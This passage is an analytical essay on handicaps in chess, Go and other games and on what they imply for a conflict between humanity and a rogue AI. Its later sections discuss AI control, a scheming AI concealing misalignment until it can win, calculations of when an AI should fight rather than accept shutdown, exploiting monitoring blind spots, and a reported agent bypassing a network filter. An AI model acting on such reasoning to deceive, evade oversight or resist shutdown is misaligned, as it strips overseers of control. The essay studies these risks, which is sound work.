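Their data included 4.25 million chess games from 2000 to 2016, 222,000 Go games from one website, 42,000 backgammon matches, and 192,000 two-player poker tournaments with an entry fee of $3.50. Every player started with a rating of zero, and the researchers updated the ratings after each result. For each type of game, they chose the update size that made the ratings predict results most accurately.

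They then measured the spread (standard deviation) of ratings among players with at least 25 matches. In a game of pure chance, past results predict nothing, so everyone's rating stays near zero. When they replaced the real results with coin flips, the standard deviation fell below one point.

| Game | Robertie's number | Standard deviation of ratings | Chance of beating a player one standard deviation weaker | Matches needed |
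|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40 | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Chess | 14 | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Backgammon | 8 | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 8 | 23 | 53% | 105 |

The last column gives the number of matches after which the better of those two players has at least a 75% chance of being ahead.

As a benchmark, the researchers replaced a random half of the chess results with coin flips, which lowered the standard deviation from 172 to 45. Backgammon and poker have standard deviations below 45, so the researchers classify both as mainly games of chance. To make chess resemble poker, they had to replace about three quarters of the results. The thesis *Finding Noble Uncertainty, A Study of Uncertainty* calls this benchmark arbitrary, since chess isn't purely a game of skill. The order of the games doesn't depend on the benchmark, though.

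These ratings give much shorter skill chains than Robertie's. Between the bottom 1% and the top 1% of regular players, there are about seven steps of 191 Elo in Go, four or five in chess, and less than one in backgammon or poker. The chains are shorter partly because this range leaves out the very best players and most beginners. Match length also matters, because players have far more time to show their skill in a 25-point backgammon match than in a short online one.

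The measured spread in skill also depends on which players are in the data. Duersch and colleagues point out that their method would classify chess as a game of chance if everyone in the data played equally well. Their Go players came from a single website and their chess players from a large database of serious games, so the wider spread in Go may partly reflect who played. Few people would call tennis a deeper game than chess, yet its standard deviation was 219, well above that of chess.

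### What a handicap stone is worth

Go has a finer scale of handicaps than chess because the weaker player can start with any number of extra stones. In even games, Black moves first and White gets about seven points in compensation, called komi. If komi is fair, moving first is worth about seven points. Passing a turn gives this advantage to the opponent, so the player who passes goes from about seven points ahead to seven behind and loses about 14 points. Each extra stone is also worth about 14 points.

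A two-stone handicap means that Black places two stones before White's first move and gives no komi. It is therefore worth about 7 + 14 = 21 points. A handicap of N stones is worth roughly

14 × N − 7 points

By this formula, three stones are worth 35 points and nine are worth 119. The formula is rough for large handicaps, because stones can reinforce or duplicate each other's effects.

Amateur ranks show a stone's value in Elo, because players one rank apart traditionally play with one stone of handicap. Weaker players have kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu, and stronger players have dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan. Ravera estimated how many ranks apart two players must be for the stronger to win 75% of even games. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo, so dividing 191 by the number of ranks gives the value of one rank.

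| Level of the players | Ranks needed for a 75% chance | Elo per rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 6 kyu | 4 | 48 |
| 5 to 3 kyu | 3 | 64 |
| 2 kyu to 3 dan | 2 | 95 |
| 4 to 6 dan | 1 | 191 |

In Go, a handicap stone is worth four times as much to strong amateurs as to weak ones. Weak players often lose 20 points through a single oversight, so a head start of 14 points rarely decides their games. An extra chess piece is also worth more to stronger players, probably for the same reason.

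### Go professionals against programs

In March 2013 the Go program Crazy Stone needed a four-stone handicap to beat Yoshio Ishida, a former top professional. By early 2018 the best programs were giving handicap stones to the best professionals.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | program received 4 stones | program won |
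| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | none | program won 4–1 |
| January 2018 | Fine Art | Ke Jie | program gave 2 stones | program won |
| December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | program gave 2 stones, but received komi | 1–1 |

AlphaGo had also overcome larger handicaps against other programs. DeepMind reported in 2016 that AlphaGo won 77% of the games in which it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones.

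Lee's two handicap games against HanDol were easier for the program than they look, because Lee gave it 7.5 points of komi, which reduced his advantage from 21 points to about 13.5. He won the first game after HanDol overlooked a capture, and lost the second.

Before programs were this strong, professionals liked to guess how many stones they would need against a perfect player, and three or four was a common answer. The games above are consistent with that guess. Ke's loss suggests that two stones weren't enough for a top professional even in 2018, but a single game can't establish a break-even point. Programs have improved since then, and nobody knows how far they are from perfect play.

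The number of stones also depends on whether the human knows the program's weaknesses. Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones, worth about 119 points by the formula above, and beat it with the ring attack.

Players of shogi, or Japanese chess, also give handicaps by removing pieces, but a player who captures a piece can later return it to the board as their own. Unlike in chess, trading pieces therefore doesn't empty the board, so the side with fewer pieces should find it easier to keep making threats. This is still a prediction, because good data on programs giving such handicaps to top professionals are hard to find.

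### Do deeper games allow larger handicaps?

The hypothesis is right about very shallow games. When both players know how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, neither can overcome a handicap that changes the result. In a deeper game, the stronger player has more ways to outplay an opponent, who also has more ways to make mistakes.

Some direct evidence suggests that skill matters more on larger boards. Cauwet and colleagues had the same programs play NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal, on boards of different sizes. The gap between the strongest and weakest programs grew from 186 Elo on a 5 × 5 board to 263 on a 6 × 6 board. In Chinese dark chess, which has hidden pieces, doubling the board raised the gap from 271 to 324.

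A longer game also gives the stronger player more moves in which to catch up. On a full-sized Go board, White might play 125 moves. To make up for two stones, White has to gain 21 points, or about 0.17 points per move. On a 9 × 9 board with 25 moves for White, White would have to gain 0.84 points per move to make up the same 21 points.

But a longer skill chain doesn't always mean skill can overcome a larger handicap. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a post on LessWrong, describes two variants of chess that need exactly the same skill. In "deca-chess", the players play ten games, and whoever wins more wins the match. In "coin-chess", they flip a three-sided coin. Two of the sides each give one player the win, and the third means they play a normal game.

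Suppose one player beats another in 75% of normal chess games, with no draws. If a tied match counts as half a win, that player scores about 95% at deca-chess, which is a lead of 516 Elo, compared with 191 in normal chess. This makes the skill chain of deca-chess more than two and a half times as long. At coin-chess the same player wins only 58% of the time. Even a perfect player can't win more than two thirds of the time against any opponent, which is below the 75% that separates levels in Robertie's method, so coin-chess has no levels by that method.

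If a normal game is exactly even when the stronger player gives up a rook, then deca-chess and coin-chess are also exactly even with that handicap. Playing more games or adding luck changes how much both the skill gap and the rook are worth in Elo. The largest handicap the stronger player can overcome stays the same, even though the three games have very different skill chains.

Poker is a counterexample from real play. It has the shortest chain in the table above, yet by the calculation in the section on poker, a player with DeepStack's edge would usually bankrupt an opponent who started with ten times as much money. This is because the stronger player can keep playing until the edge outweighs the luck.

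So we can't predict the largest handicap that skill can overcome in a game from the length of its skill chain alone. We also need to know how much a handicap lowers a player's chance of winning that game against an equally strong opponent.

### Why the existing comparisons are unreliable

Handicaps in different games have no common unit, so nobody can tell just by looking at the boards whether a knight in chess is a bigger handicap than two stones in Go.

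Converting both handicaps into Elo helps only a little in comparing them. Kaufman estimated that a knight was worth about 500 points at an average rating of 2000. Two stones are worth 21 points on the board, one and a half times the value of one stone, or about 290 Elo between amateurs of 4 to 6 dan. By this measure a knight is the larger handicap. But both values rise steeply with skill, and nobody has measured them for a top professional facing a superhuman program, so it isn't clear whether Leela beating grandmasters after giving up a knight is more impressive than Fine Art beating Ke after giving him two stones.

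The goal of a game also changes how much a handicap helps. In Killall-Go, Black starts with many extra stones but has to capture everything White plays. A handicap that would be hopeless for White in normal Go can then be fair, because White wins if even one group survives.

Thinking time can matter more than the choice of game. Leela's rook-odds bot performed almost 600 points better in blitz than in classical chess, a difference of about three levels of a skill chain, even though the game and the handicap were the same. Comparing blitz chess with slow Go would therefore mostly measure the effect of thinking time.

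Developers have also put much more work into handicap play in some games than in others. In 2024 Leela did more than 400 Elo points better at knight odds than Komodo had at the same speed a few years earlier, a gain of over two levels, though chess hadn't become any deeper. Someone comparing games in 2021 would have concluded that skill can't make up for a knight against a grandmaster. The results for shogi, or for Go at three or four stones, may be just as misleading until someone trains programs seriously for those handicaps.

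### A better test

A proper test would use the same kind of player in every game. The Erdős Institute's *determination of skill in games* proposes training programs like AlphaZero on each game and saving versions that range from random to nearly perfect play. This avoids relying on human ratings, which depend on who plays each game. Stephenson and colleagues similarly suggest testing a standard set of games with many programs.

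Neither proposal includes handicaps, but researchers could add them. They would first have equally strong versions play each other at every handicap to measure how much each one helps. Handicaps that give the player receiving them a 90% chance of beating an equal would then count as the same size in chess, Go or shogi. Researchers would have to measure this at several skill levels, since the same extra knight or stone gives better players a larger advantage.

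Next, the researchers would match stronger versions against weaker ones and increase the handicap until the score was even. The stronger versions would need to train on handicap games against weaker opponents, and the weaker versions would need to practice using their advantage. Both sides would get a fixed amount of search, and the researchers would repeat the matches with larger and smaller amounts.

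Hintze's experiment with Stockfish, described earlier, covers part of this for chess, but without the training. The test would support the hypothesis if a given number of levels on the skill chain overcame larger handicaps in deeper games. The final stage would still need human players, because a weak program doesn't make the same mistakes as a weak person.

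## The dispute over what chess handicaps show about AI and humanity

Chess handicaps entered the debate about AI as a reply to Robert Miles, who compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. As titotal quotes him, Miles thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

Miles is right that one can often predict the result without predicting the moves. Stockfish will almost certainly beat an amateur in a normal game. Even an amateur with a clever plan should expect to lose, because the plan probably has a flaw the amateur can't see.

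But that prediction depends on the starting position as well as the gap in skill. Stockfish won't win with a lone king, and we can predict that without knowing its moves too. titotal objected that Miles's reasoning relies only on the gap in skill, so it would also prove that Stockfish beats an amateur who has an extra queen, when titotal had just won nine out of ten such games.

### The steps of titotal's argument

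titotal's argument rests on three claims:

- For any level of skill, some handicap is too large to overcome.
- An AI much more intelligent than people could face a handicap that large.
- A rogue AI, meaning one that acts against the wishes of the people running it, would face such a handicap if they discovered it early.

If all three claims are true, people would beat a rogue AI that they caught early enough, however intelligent it was. titotal concluded only that the smarter side wouldn't obviously win, which follows even if the last claim is just possibly true.

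Any chess player will lose if their handicap is large enough, which is clear without playing a game. One reader of titotal's post on LessWrong saw no value in the experiment for this reason, since anyone can beat a smarter opponent with enough extra options. Another reader thought it was worth running because the result could have been different. If Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming material disadvantage, that reader would have moved somewhat towards Miles's view.

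titotal also suggested that a less intelligent AI under human control might beat a much more intelligent rogue one. Matches between engines support this, at least for modest gaps. Stockfish 14 could match the newer Stockfish 17 when it had enough extra thinking time.

It is harder to say whether a handicap that large could arise outside a game. In chess, the stronger player agrees to it. An amateur who starts level with Stockfish will never get a queen ahead by playing well, so the advantage has to come from something other than the amateur's skill. titotal argued that a new AI would start out depending on people for its electricity and servers, with all the world's militaries against it: "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm." These conditions make a very large initial gap in resources plausible.

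The claim about catching the AI early drew the most objections. A commenter on titotal's blog argued that detecting deceit is a contest of intelligence, so a superintelligent AI would hide the fight until it had secured victory. A LessWrong reader similarly argued that a clever player with few resources would cooperate, make allies and hide while building up strength. The reader concluded that a story in which the AI goes to war at its weakest has it choosing a worse strategy than a human would in its place.

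These objections are serious because, if they are right, the AI's skill would affect the size of its handicap. A chess engine can't use its skill to get its queen back before the game starts. But the objections hold only if the AI is already good enough at hiding when it first has something to hide. When LessWrong's moderators featured titotal's post, one wrote that some advantage might still let people defeat a less powerful AI, even if a vastly superhuman one could win from an extreme disadvantage. We can't learn from chess whether people would face the weaker or the stronger kind first.

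### No exchange rate for a queen

titotal conceded that the experiment says very little about what would count as a queen's advantage in a real conflict. An extra queen gives a player 30% more material, but titotal thought humanity would need far more than 30% more people, since generals have often won battles while heavily outnumbered. Lanchester's square law gives the same answer. An army with 30% more soldiers loses if the enemy's soldiers are more than 1.3², or 1.69, times as effective.

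Even within chess, percentages of material are a poor guide to how much a handicap matters. On the usual piece values, titotal had about 15% more material than Stockfish when Stockfish was missing a rook and 18% more when Stockfish was missing both bishops. Yet titotal found the missing rook much harder to exploit.

One critic on LessWrong thought the experiment gave "essentially zero information about any question of importance", because the threshold in a real confrontation can't be inferred from the one in chess. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to estimate the real threshold from chess, but it is less fair to titotal's reply to Miles, which needed only one case where the superior player loses.

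### How the handicap bots changed the debate

Some readers doubted from the start that Stockfish was a fair test. In 2023 the commenters lc and gwern discussed its two weaknesses: it expects perfect replies, and its developers never prepared it for games without a queen. One commenter compared Stockfish to an AI that needs a laboratory to build something dangerous but never sends the instructions, because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see through the plan. The same commenter wondered whether someone could use the huge collections of online games to build an engine that tricks weaker players. Leela's developers later built something close to this.

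The commenter simplegeometry told titotal's readers about the queen-odds bot and put its strength at about 2000 to 2900 on Lichess, depending on the time control. titotal's Lichess rating for rapid games was 1600. Even against a 2000-rated opponent, the Elo formula gives a 1600-rated player an expected score of only 9%, compared with titotal's 90% against Stockfish.

A reviewer later wrote that the bot had "severely undermined" the post's main empirical result. The criticism is correct about the size of the handicap. titotal wrote that an amateur needs only an extra queen to beat a grandmaster or Stockfish, and used the queen-odds games to show that Miles's reasoning leads to a false conclusion. For a player of titotal's strength against this bot, that conclusion would have been true.

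The part about grandmasters was doubtful even in 2023, because titotal had not played one at queen odds. Another reader pointed out that the grandmaster Aman Hambleton had reached a rating of about 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn within the first few moves of every game. He complicated positions, refused trades and relied on his opponents to run short of time. The reader guessed that in 15-minute games a player rated 1800 might beat Hambleton.

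titotal's claim that a limit exists survives all this, because a larger handicap still does the job. A near-beginner beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights, and a player of titotal's strength might break even against it with the queen and both rooks missing. So the reply to Miles still works, but with "an extra queen" replaced by something larger and less certain.

### Do people place the limit too low?

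Many people now see the odds bots differently, as evidence that observers underestimate how large a handicap skill can overcome. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says many people have a strong intuition that structural advantages beat intelligence in a conflict, and recommends playing Leela to add nuance to that intuition. It also reports that a friend of the analyst said they understood AI risk better after a conversation about the bot.

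Even Kaufman, who works on the bots, has revised his expectations. In 2020 he thought a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster in rapid chess. In March 2025 he agreed that there must be limits but wrote that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were". A reader copied his remarks into the comments on titotal's post.

But people also overestimated engines that nobody had trained for handicaps, and later underestimated what such training could achieve. Before reading titotal's results, one LessWrong reader predicted that titotal would win 1% of games at queen odds and 50% with Stockfish missing a queen and a rook. Most forecasts of Smerdon's match also favoured Komodo, which lost.

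A program that wins at some handicap proves that skill can overcome that handicap against that opponent, but a loss shows only that this program couldn't do it, and a better one might. gwern made this point in 2023, calling experiments like titotal's lower bounds. Nobody has a comparable upper bound on the handicap that skill can overcome against humans, except for handicaps so large that even a weak player wins easily.

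It is also unclear how far today's bots are from that bound. The LeelaPieceOdds analyst suspects there is room for moderate but not huge improvement. Leela learned from a model of how people play in general, so a bot could improve on it by studying a particular opponent's past games and learning which mistakes that person tends to make.

### The same handicaps in slow games

Humans do better against handicapped engines in slow games, which counts against the view that people greatly underestimate how large a handicap skill can overcome. Leela's rook-odds bot beats nearly anyone at blitz, but in the slow games in Jerusalem it played only about as well as a FIDE master.

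The break-even rating for queen odds in classical chess is an extrapolation. In March 2025, Kaufman expected a typical international master (rated 2400) to outscore the queen-odds bot with five minutes each plus three seconds a move, and a typical FIDE master (2300) to score less than it, which implies a break-even rating of about 2350. If slow play is worth 500 rating points, as Kaufman usually assumes, the figure for classical chess is about 1850. His classical estimates for smaller handicaps fall by 200 rating points for each extra point of material on his scale, and extending that trend to a queen gives 1600.

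A decent club player could therefore probably beat the queen-odds bot in a slow game, but titotal, rated about 1100, probably could not. Assuming a break-even rating between 1600 and 1850, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of only 1% to 5%.

So the limit depends heavily on how long the weaker side has to think and how well it plays. The comparison with AI depends on whether people would have time to consider each step, which can't be determined from the chess games.

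Supporters of an approach called AI control want to restrict and monitor AIs that might be untrustworthy, and have them do safety research anyway. A chess program without its queen looks like a small version of an AI in that position, but results at queen odds don't address the LeelaPieceOdds analyst's reasons for doubting that the approach will work. The analyst mostly agrees with its supporters about how plausible it is that an AI of near-human ability would escape. The analyst doubts the approach because telling good research from research that only looks good takes a great deal of human work, and because developers will keep making the AI cleverer and giving it more tools when it fails.

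### AlphaZero and the limits of superintelligence

Another argument for limits draws on both how a superhuman program plays chess and what it can do without a queen. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, posted an edited excerpt as *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* ("ANI" is artificial narrow intelligence, such as a chess program). The excerpt uses DeepMind's AlphaZero to argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

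In 2017 AlphaZero learned chess in less than a day of self-play and then beat Stockfish convincingly. Sanders would bet his life savings that it could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters working together before they won one. But he finds it just as informative that AlphaZero discovered no secret shortcut to winning. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and DeepMind's researchers found that its network calculated many of the same things people do, such as who has more material. Experts can follow most of its moves. It also lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish.

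Human chess didn't change much afterwards either. Sanders thinks the main lessons were to advance the pawn in front of the king's rook a little more often and to worry a little less about giving up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces.

Sanders also estimated how strong AlphaZero would be if it started without its queen. He put its rating at about 3500 and a pawn's value at about 200 rating points, and concluded that its effective strength would fall to about 1500. He expected that a grandmaster rated 2500 should then "reliably crush" it.

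Subtracting a fixed number of points for each pawn is a poor method, because a handicap's value depends on who is playing. Sanders's figure of 1500 is far too low for fast games, since Leela's break-even point at 5'+3" is about 2350. For classical chess, though, it is not far below the 1600 to 1850 extrapolated above, and a 2500 grandmaster with plenty of time probably would crush any current program that gave up its queen.

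Sanders expects physics to similarly limit a superintelligent AI in everything else it does. If someone asked it to make paperclips more efficiently, he thinks it would recommend the same things as a human consultant, such as good equipment, economies of scale and factories near their materials, but get the details right more often. If someone asked it to design a fusion power plant, it would still have to run experiments to find out what its simulations had missed.

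Few people would defend literal omnipotence, so the more useful claim to examine is that superhuman play looks like good human play done better. There is some evidence against it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and tested grandmasters on positions that illustrate them. In one, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop without any immediate attack, then keeps bringing out its pieces. The grandmasters missed some of AlphaZero's ideas, which went against common principles of good play. But after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster who had missed one idea found the right move in a new position based on it. So AlphaZero had found ideas that top players didn't know, and they could understand at least some of them once shown.

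### Is chess too simple to tell?

In reply to Sanders, Matt Clancy suggested that chess may be too constrained for anyone to discover radically new ideas in it. He thought Go would be a useful comparison because it has a much larger space of strategies.

The comparison partly supports him. Another commenter on Sanders's post noted that the best Go programs play openings that differ from those of 2015, including early corner invasions that people had thought were bad, and that human players have since copied them. But people can still beat the programs with enough handicap stones, or on equal terms with the ring attack.

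Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, made the more general objection that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in more complicated and less well understood domains. His example at the simple end was tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence can't beat a short computer program. His example at the other end was a war between 21st-century Russia and the whole of 11th-century Earth, which Russia would win easily with tanks and, if necessary, nuclear weapons. He placed chess much closer to tic-tac-toe.

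Another commenter thought the opposite was at least as likely, because extra intelligence may stop helping sooner in a complicated domain. They also pointed out that modern Russia would bring its whole economy to the war. It is much less obvious that 200 people would win if they arrived in the 11th century with only modern knowledge. This is a good objection to the example, since the dispute is about what intelligence can do without resources.

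A reader of titotal's post added that the real world is uncertain in a way that chess isn't. For example, a much smarter person would hardly be better than anyone else at predicting the weather on a particular day next year. In such situations, as in backgammon, intelligence helps on average over a long time but might not decide a single contest.

The evidence from games doesn't settle who is right. In NoGo and Chinese dark chess, the gap between good and bad programs grew with board size, as Yudkowsky would expect. But a game can have many levels of skill without letting the better player overcome a larger handicap. So even if the real world is far deeper than chess, we couldn't infer from that alone how much a resource advantage would matter there.

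One version of the objection, from a reader of titotal's post, does connect directly with the handicap results. The reader suggested that humans play the "game" of real life like a four-year-old who is on a third game of chess and keeps forgetting the rules. If so, extra resources would help people as little as an extra queen helped titotal as a child. titotal also concluded that a player has to understand the game well enough to use an advantage.

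Much of the disagreement about resources may therefore come from different views of how well people would use them. Someone who thinks humanity resembles the adult titotal will expect a large advantage to be decisive, but anyone who sees it as more like the child will expect humanity to waste that advantage.

### How well general models play

All the strong results above come from programs that do nothing but play one game. The AI systems people worry about are general models, such as those behind chatbots, and these play chess far worse than Stockfish or Leela.

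In August 2025 the data science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general-purpose AI models. Chessdom gives the winner, OpenAI's o3, an estimated human rating of 1686, and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, 1395. McShane's *LLM chess* (2025) called the play "woeful", though much better than a couple of years earlier, when ChatGPT kept making illegal moves. In one game of the final, o3 lost its queen for a bishop on move 12. Five moves later Grok let a knight attack its king and queen at once, which lost the queen, and it went on to lose the game. When players make mistakes this large, even an advantage as big as a queen may not decide the result.

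Ratings from 2026 are higher but inconsistent. In April, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro led one chess leaderboard of 265 models with a rating of 1869. But *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, and none beat a version of Maia that plays like a human amateur. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The tests used different models and rules, so their results aren't directly comparable.

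The most recent comparison, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026), introduces Queen, a language model trained specifically for chess and rated 2697 on the Lichess scale. The paper gives Queen an expected score of 97.4% against OpenAI's Sol and 94.6% against Google's Gemini, both set to reason at length. Those scores put Sol at about 2070 and Gemini at about 2200, but the ratings are approximate because each model played only 32 games.

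Special training accounts for most of the difference. Queen gained 915 points over seven rounds of training. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes another language model that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess, compared with about 1750 for the general model GPT-3.5 in 2023.

The general models' ratings weaken the analogy with Stockfish, since no general model has yet shown that level of superiority over people at chess when working out its own moves. But a model that can use a computer could run Stockfish and copy its moves, so its own rating would hardly matter. Similarly, a language model that consulted a poker solver played far better than one that didn't.

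## How a contest between AI and humanity differs from a game

In a handicap game, both players know when play begins, what each side has and which moves are legal. In a conflict between AI and humanity, one or both sides might know none of this. titotal listed secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal among the differences, and thought they all favoured the more intelligent side. Evidence from games supports only part of that view. The best programs at Stratego and fog-of-war chess have smaller margins over top humans than chess engines do, so secret information doesn't obviously help the better player.

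### Timing and concealment

A chess engine without its queen has to play when the clock starts, whereas titotal's critics thought an AI would hide until it was sure of winning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn", and *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains why an AI might make one. If people discover that an AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals they don't want it to have, they will probably shut it down or modify it. Either would stop it from achieving those goals, so it has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contrasts this with a car maker recalling a faulty model, because by the time anyone noticed the problem, the AI might have made many copies of itself and broken into the systems meant to shut it down.

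*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes attempts to produce a treacherous turn in simple programs that learn by trial and error. The programs were trained in simulated worlds that contained an observer and rewarded them for turning treacherous. None learned to do it, although the researchers could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training data. The programs were probably too simple to predict what an observer would do, so this is weak evidence about more capable AIs.

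The board game Diplomacy resembles a contest between AI and humanity more closely than chess does, because its players negotiate in private and can break their promises. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program, as an example of how deception can help a player win. But Diplomacy players expect betrayal, and they can't switch off a rival as humans might switch off an AI.

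Concealment also has drawbacks. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can either confront people or keep obeying and risk being shut down. In the model, confrontation always succeeds. This leaves out the handicap, but it is easy to add.

Suppose an AI wants to run for the next 100 days, and people have a 1% chance of shutting it down after each day. If it obeys, it can expect to run for about 63 days. If it fights, it gets all 100 days by winning and none by losing, so fighting is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above about 63%. With a 5% daily risk of shutdown, it can expect only about 20 days from obeying, so a chance of winning above about 20% is enough. A greater threat of shutdown therefore makes the AI willing to fight at worse odds, which makes a fight more likely.

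The AI could also wait and fight later. Suppose its chance of winning a fight is 1% today and doubles every year, but each year there is a 30% risk that people discover it or a rival AI defeats it. After six years it would have a 64% chance of winning if it had lasted that long, and a 12% chance of having done so, which gives an overall chance of about 7.5%. Waiting is therefore much better than attacking now. But if the yearly risk is 60%, each year of waiting cuts its overall chance by a fifth, so its best option is to attack at once, with a 1% chance of winning.

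titotal's critics are probably right that an AI has good reason to wait if it gains power quickly and has few rivals. An AI that improves slowly, or expects its developers to replace it soon, has much less reason to wait. If such AIs exist, some may try early and fail, which would warn people about the others.

How long an AI can hide also depends on how often it has to do something suspicious. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention, because someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon needs to get past its refusals only once but has to avoid detection on every attempt. The same applies to a hiding AI. If each suspicious act has a 1% chance of exposing it, it has only a 13% chance of staying hidden through 200 of them.

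That calculation assumes that every act gives people a fresh chance to notice. If their monitoring has a blind spot, as KataGo had for ring-shaped groups, an AI that finds it can use it repeatedly. Ben Edelman, a computer scientist who has written with Barak, doubted on LessWrong that even a superhuman AI could hide its tampering almost perfectly, and expected people to be alarmed when some of the damage came to light. A critic worried that developers might then train the AI not to repeat whatever they had caught, and that it could learn to hide its tampering better instead of stopping.

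An AI can't choose when a conflict starts if people discover first that it is misaligned. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional company that learns its best model is misaligned. The model resists being shut down, and two other companies are only a month behind. The story isn't evidence, but it shows how people could start a conflict before an AI is ready.

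### Resources that change before and during the conflict

Unlike a chess engine, an AI could gain resources over time, much as a StarCraft player rebuilds an economy. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined an AI-run organisation, trained to maximise profit, that might sell cheaper goods than human companies but also influence governments and extort people. The economist Robin Hanson, who is sceptical of such scenarios, quotes this one in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*. In Christiano's account, the shareholders may be able to keep the profits as long as they control the organisation's computers or the signal that rewards it, but owning the shares may not help them if they lose that control.

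How far behind an AI starts depends partly on what companies have already let it do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, and writing code isn't the same as controlling the computers it runs on. But an AI that writes most of a company's software has many more chances to plant something harmful than one that only answers questions.

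Companies can also take access away. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that one of OpenAI's agents had bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other use of tools by its most capable models, including in training and testing. So an AI's handicap can grow as well as shrink, if people notice a problem and are willing to accept the disruption of a pause. A pause becomes more disruptive as a company hands over more of its work, because fewer people can still do that work without the AI.

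One reader of titotal's blog pointed out that an AI also starts with some advantages. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and it can think so much faster than people that they might not have time to respond. In chess, Leela's rook-odds bot does much better in blitz than in slow games, which give its human opponents far longer to think. An AI that could force people to make decisions quickly might benefit similarly, without being more intelligent. People would do better if they could slow the conflict down, for example by cutting network connections.

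Compounding also matters in a contest between AI and humanity. A StarCraft player whose opponent's economy is growing faster should attack while they still have the larger army, but people may have little reason to act against an AI while it is making money for them and appears to obey.

### AI tools on the human side

In a contest with AI, humans might have AI tools of their own. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has its own long-term plans with people who have AI tools. They ask the reader to imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

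Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because people can test the design before building it. Maximising a country's wealth over a generation is a long-term goal because nobody can be confident that a strategy works until someone has carried it out. They argue that people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than short-term ones in several important areas. Otherwise, people could get most of the same abilities from short-term AIs, which would have no plans of their own.

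They doubt that long-term AIs would have such an advantage, because the world is chaotic. Better computer models greatly improve weather forecasts for the next few days, but for a day far in the future they are hardly better than simple averages. They think the same is true of business and politics, where an elaborate plan can fail because of events that no intelligence could predict. If so, superhuman skill would help an engineer much more than a chief executive.

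As evidence, they cite Swedish men's test scores from military conscription. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. But companies may not choose the best leaders, and leaders also need experience and skills that the test doesn't measure. When a critic raised such objections, Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

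Chess better supports the claim about tools. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that such teams seem to have had no major tournaments since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner had become unnecessary. Even so, a person can avoid being outplayed by Stockfish by playing the moves that another copy of Stockfish recommends. Equal tools can therefore remove most of the skill gap, but the person no longer makes the decisions.

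Copying an engine's moves works only if the engine picks moves that help its user win. A critic told Edelman that AIs assigned to defend people might help to disempower them. Edelman asked whether this assumed that the defending AIs also had long-term goals. He also argued that short-term tools would be useless against a hostile AI only if deceptive misalignment were extremely consistent, not just common. His argument is strongest if people can tell which tools are reliable.

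*Deception Chess* describes a game designed to study that problem. A human player with three human advisers plays against the chess engine Komodo. One adviser is honest, and the other two are trying to make the player lose. The player doesn't know which adviser is honest, and a dishonest one can recommend moves that look reasonable.

Whether a player should take advice from such a source depends on how well they would do alone. Suppose a player would win 90% of games with an honest adviser and none with a dishonest one. A player who would win only 10% of games alone should follow the adviser if there is more than an 11% chance that the adviser is honest, but a player who would win 80% alone should do so only if that chance is above 89%. Similarly, people who are far ahead of an AI should be much more careful about relying on other AIs than people who are losing.

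### Allies and human coordination

Using several AIs might reduce the danger that all of them are hostile. *The polarity problem* compares a large population of AIs, 10% of which are aligned, with a single superintelligence that has a 10% chance of being aligned. The population seems better for humanity, because some of the AIs will be on humanity's side.

This depends on the AIs being independent. If ten AIs each have a separate 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. A thousand copies of a single AI probably share its goals, so the chance that any of them is aligned may still be only 10%. Even if some AIs are aligned, they may be too few to win. By Lanchester's square law, if 10% of the AIs were allies and the other 90% fought as one army, each ally would have to be more than 81 times as effective as an enemy. But the hostile AIs might not fight together,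 because AIs with incompatible goals also threaten each other.

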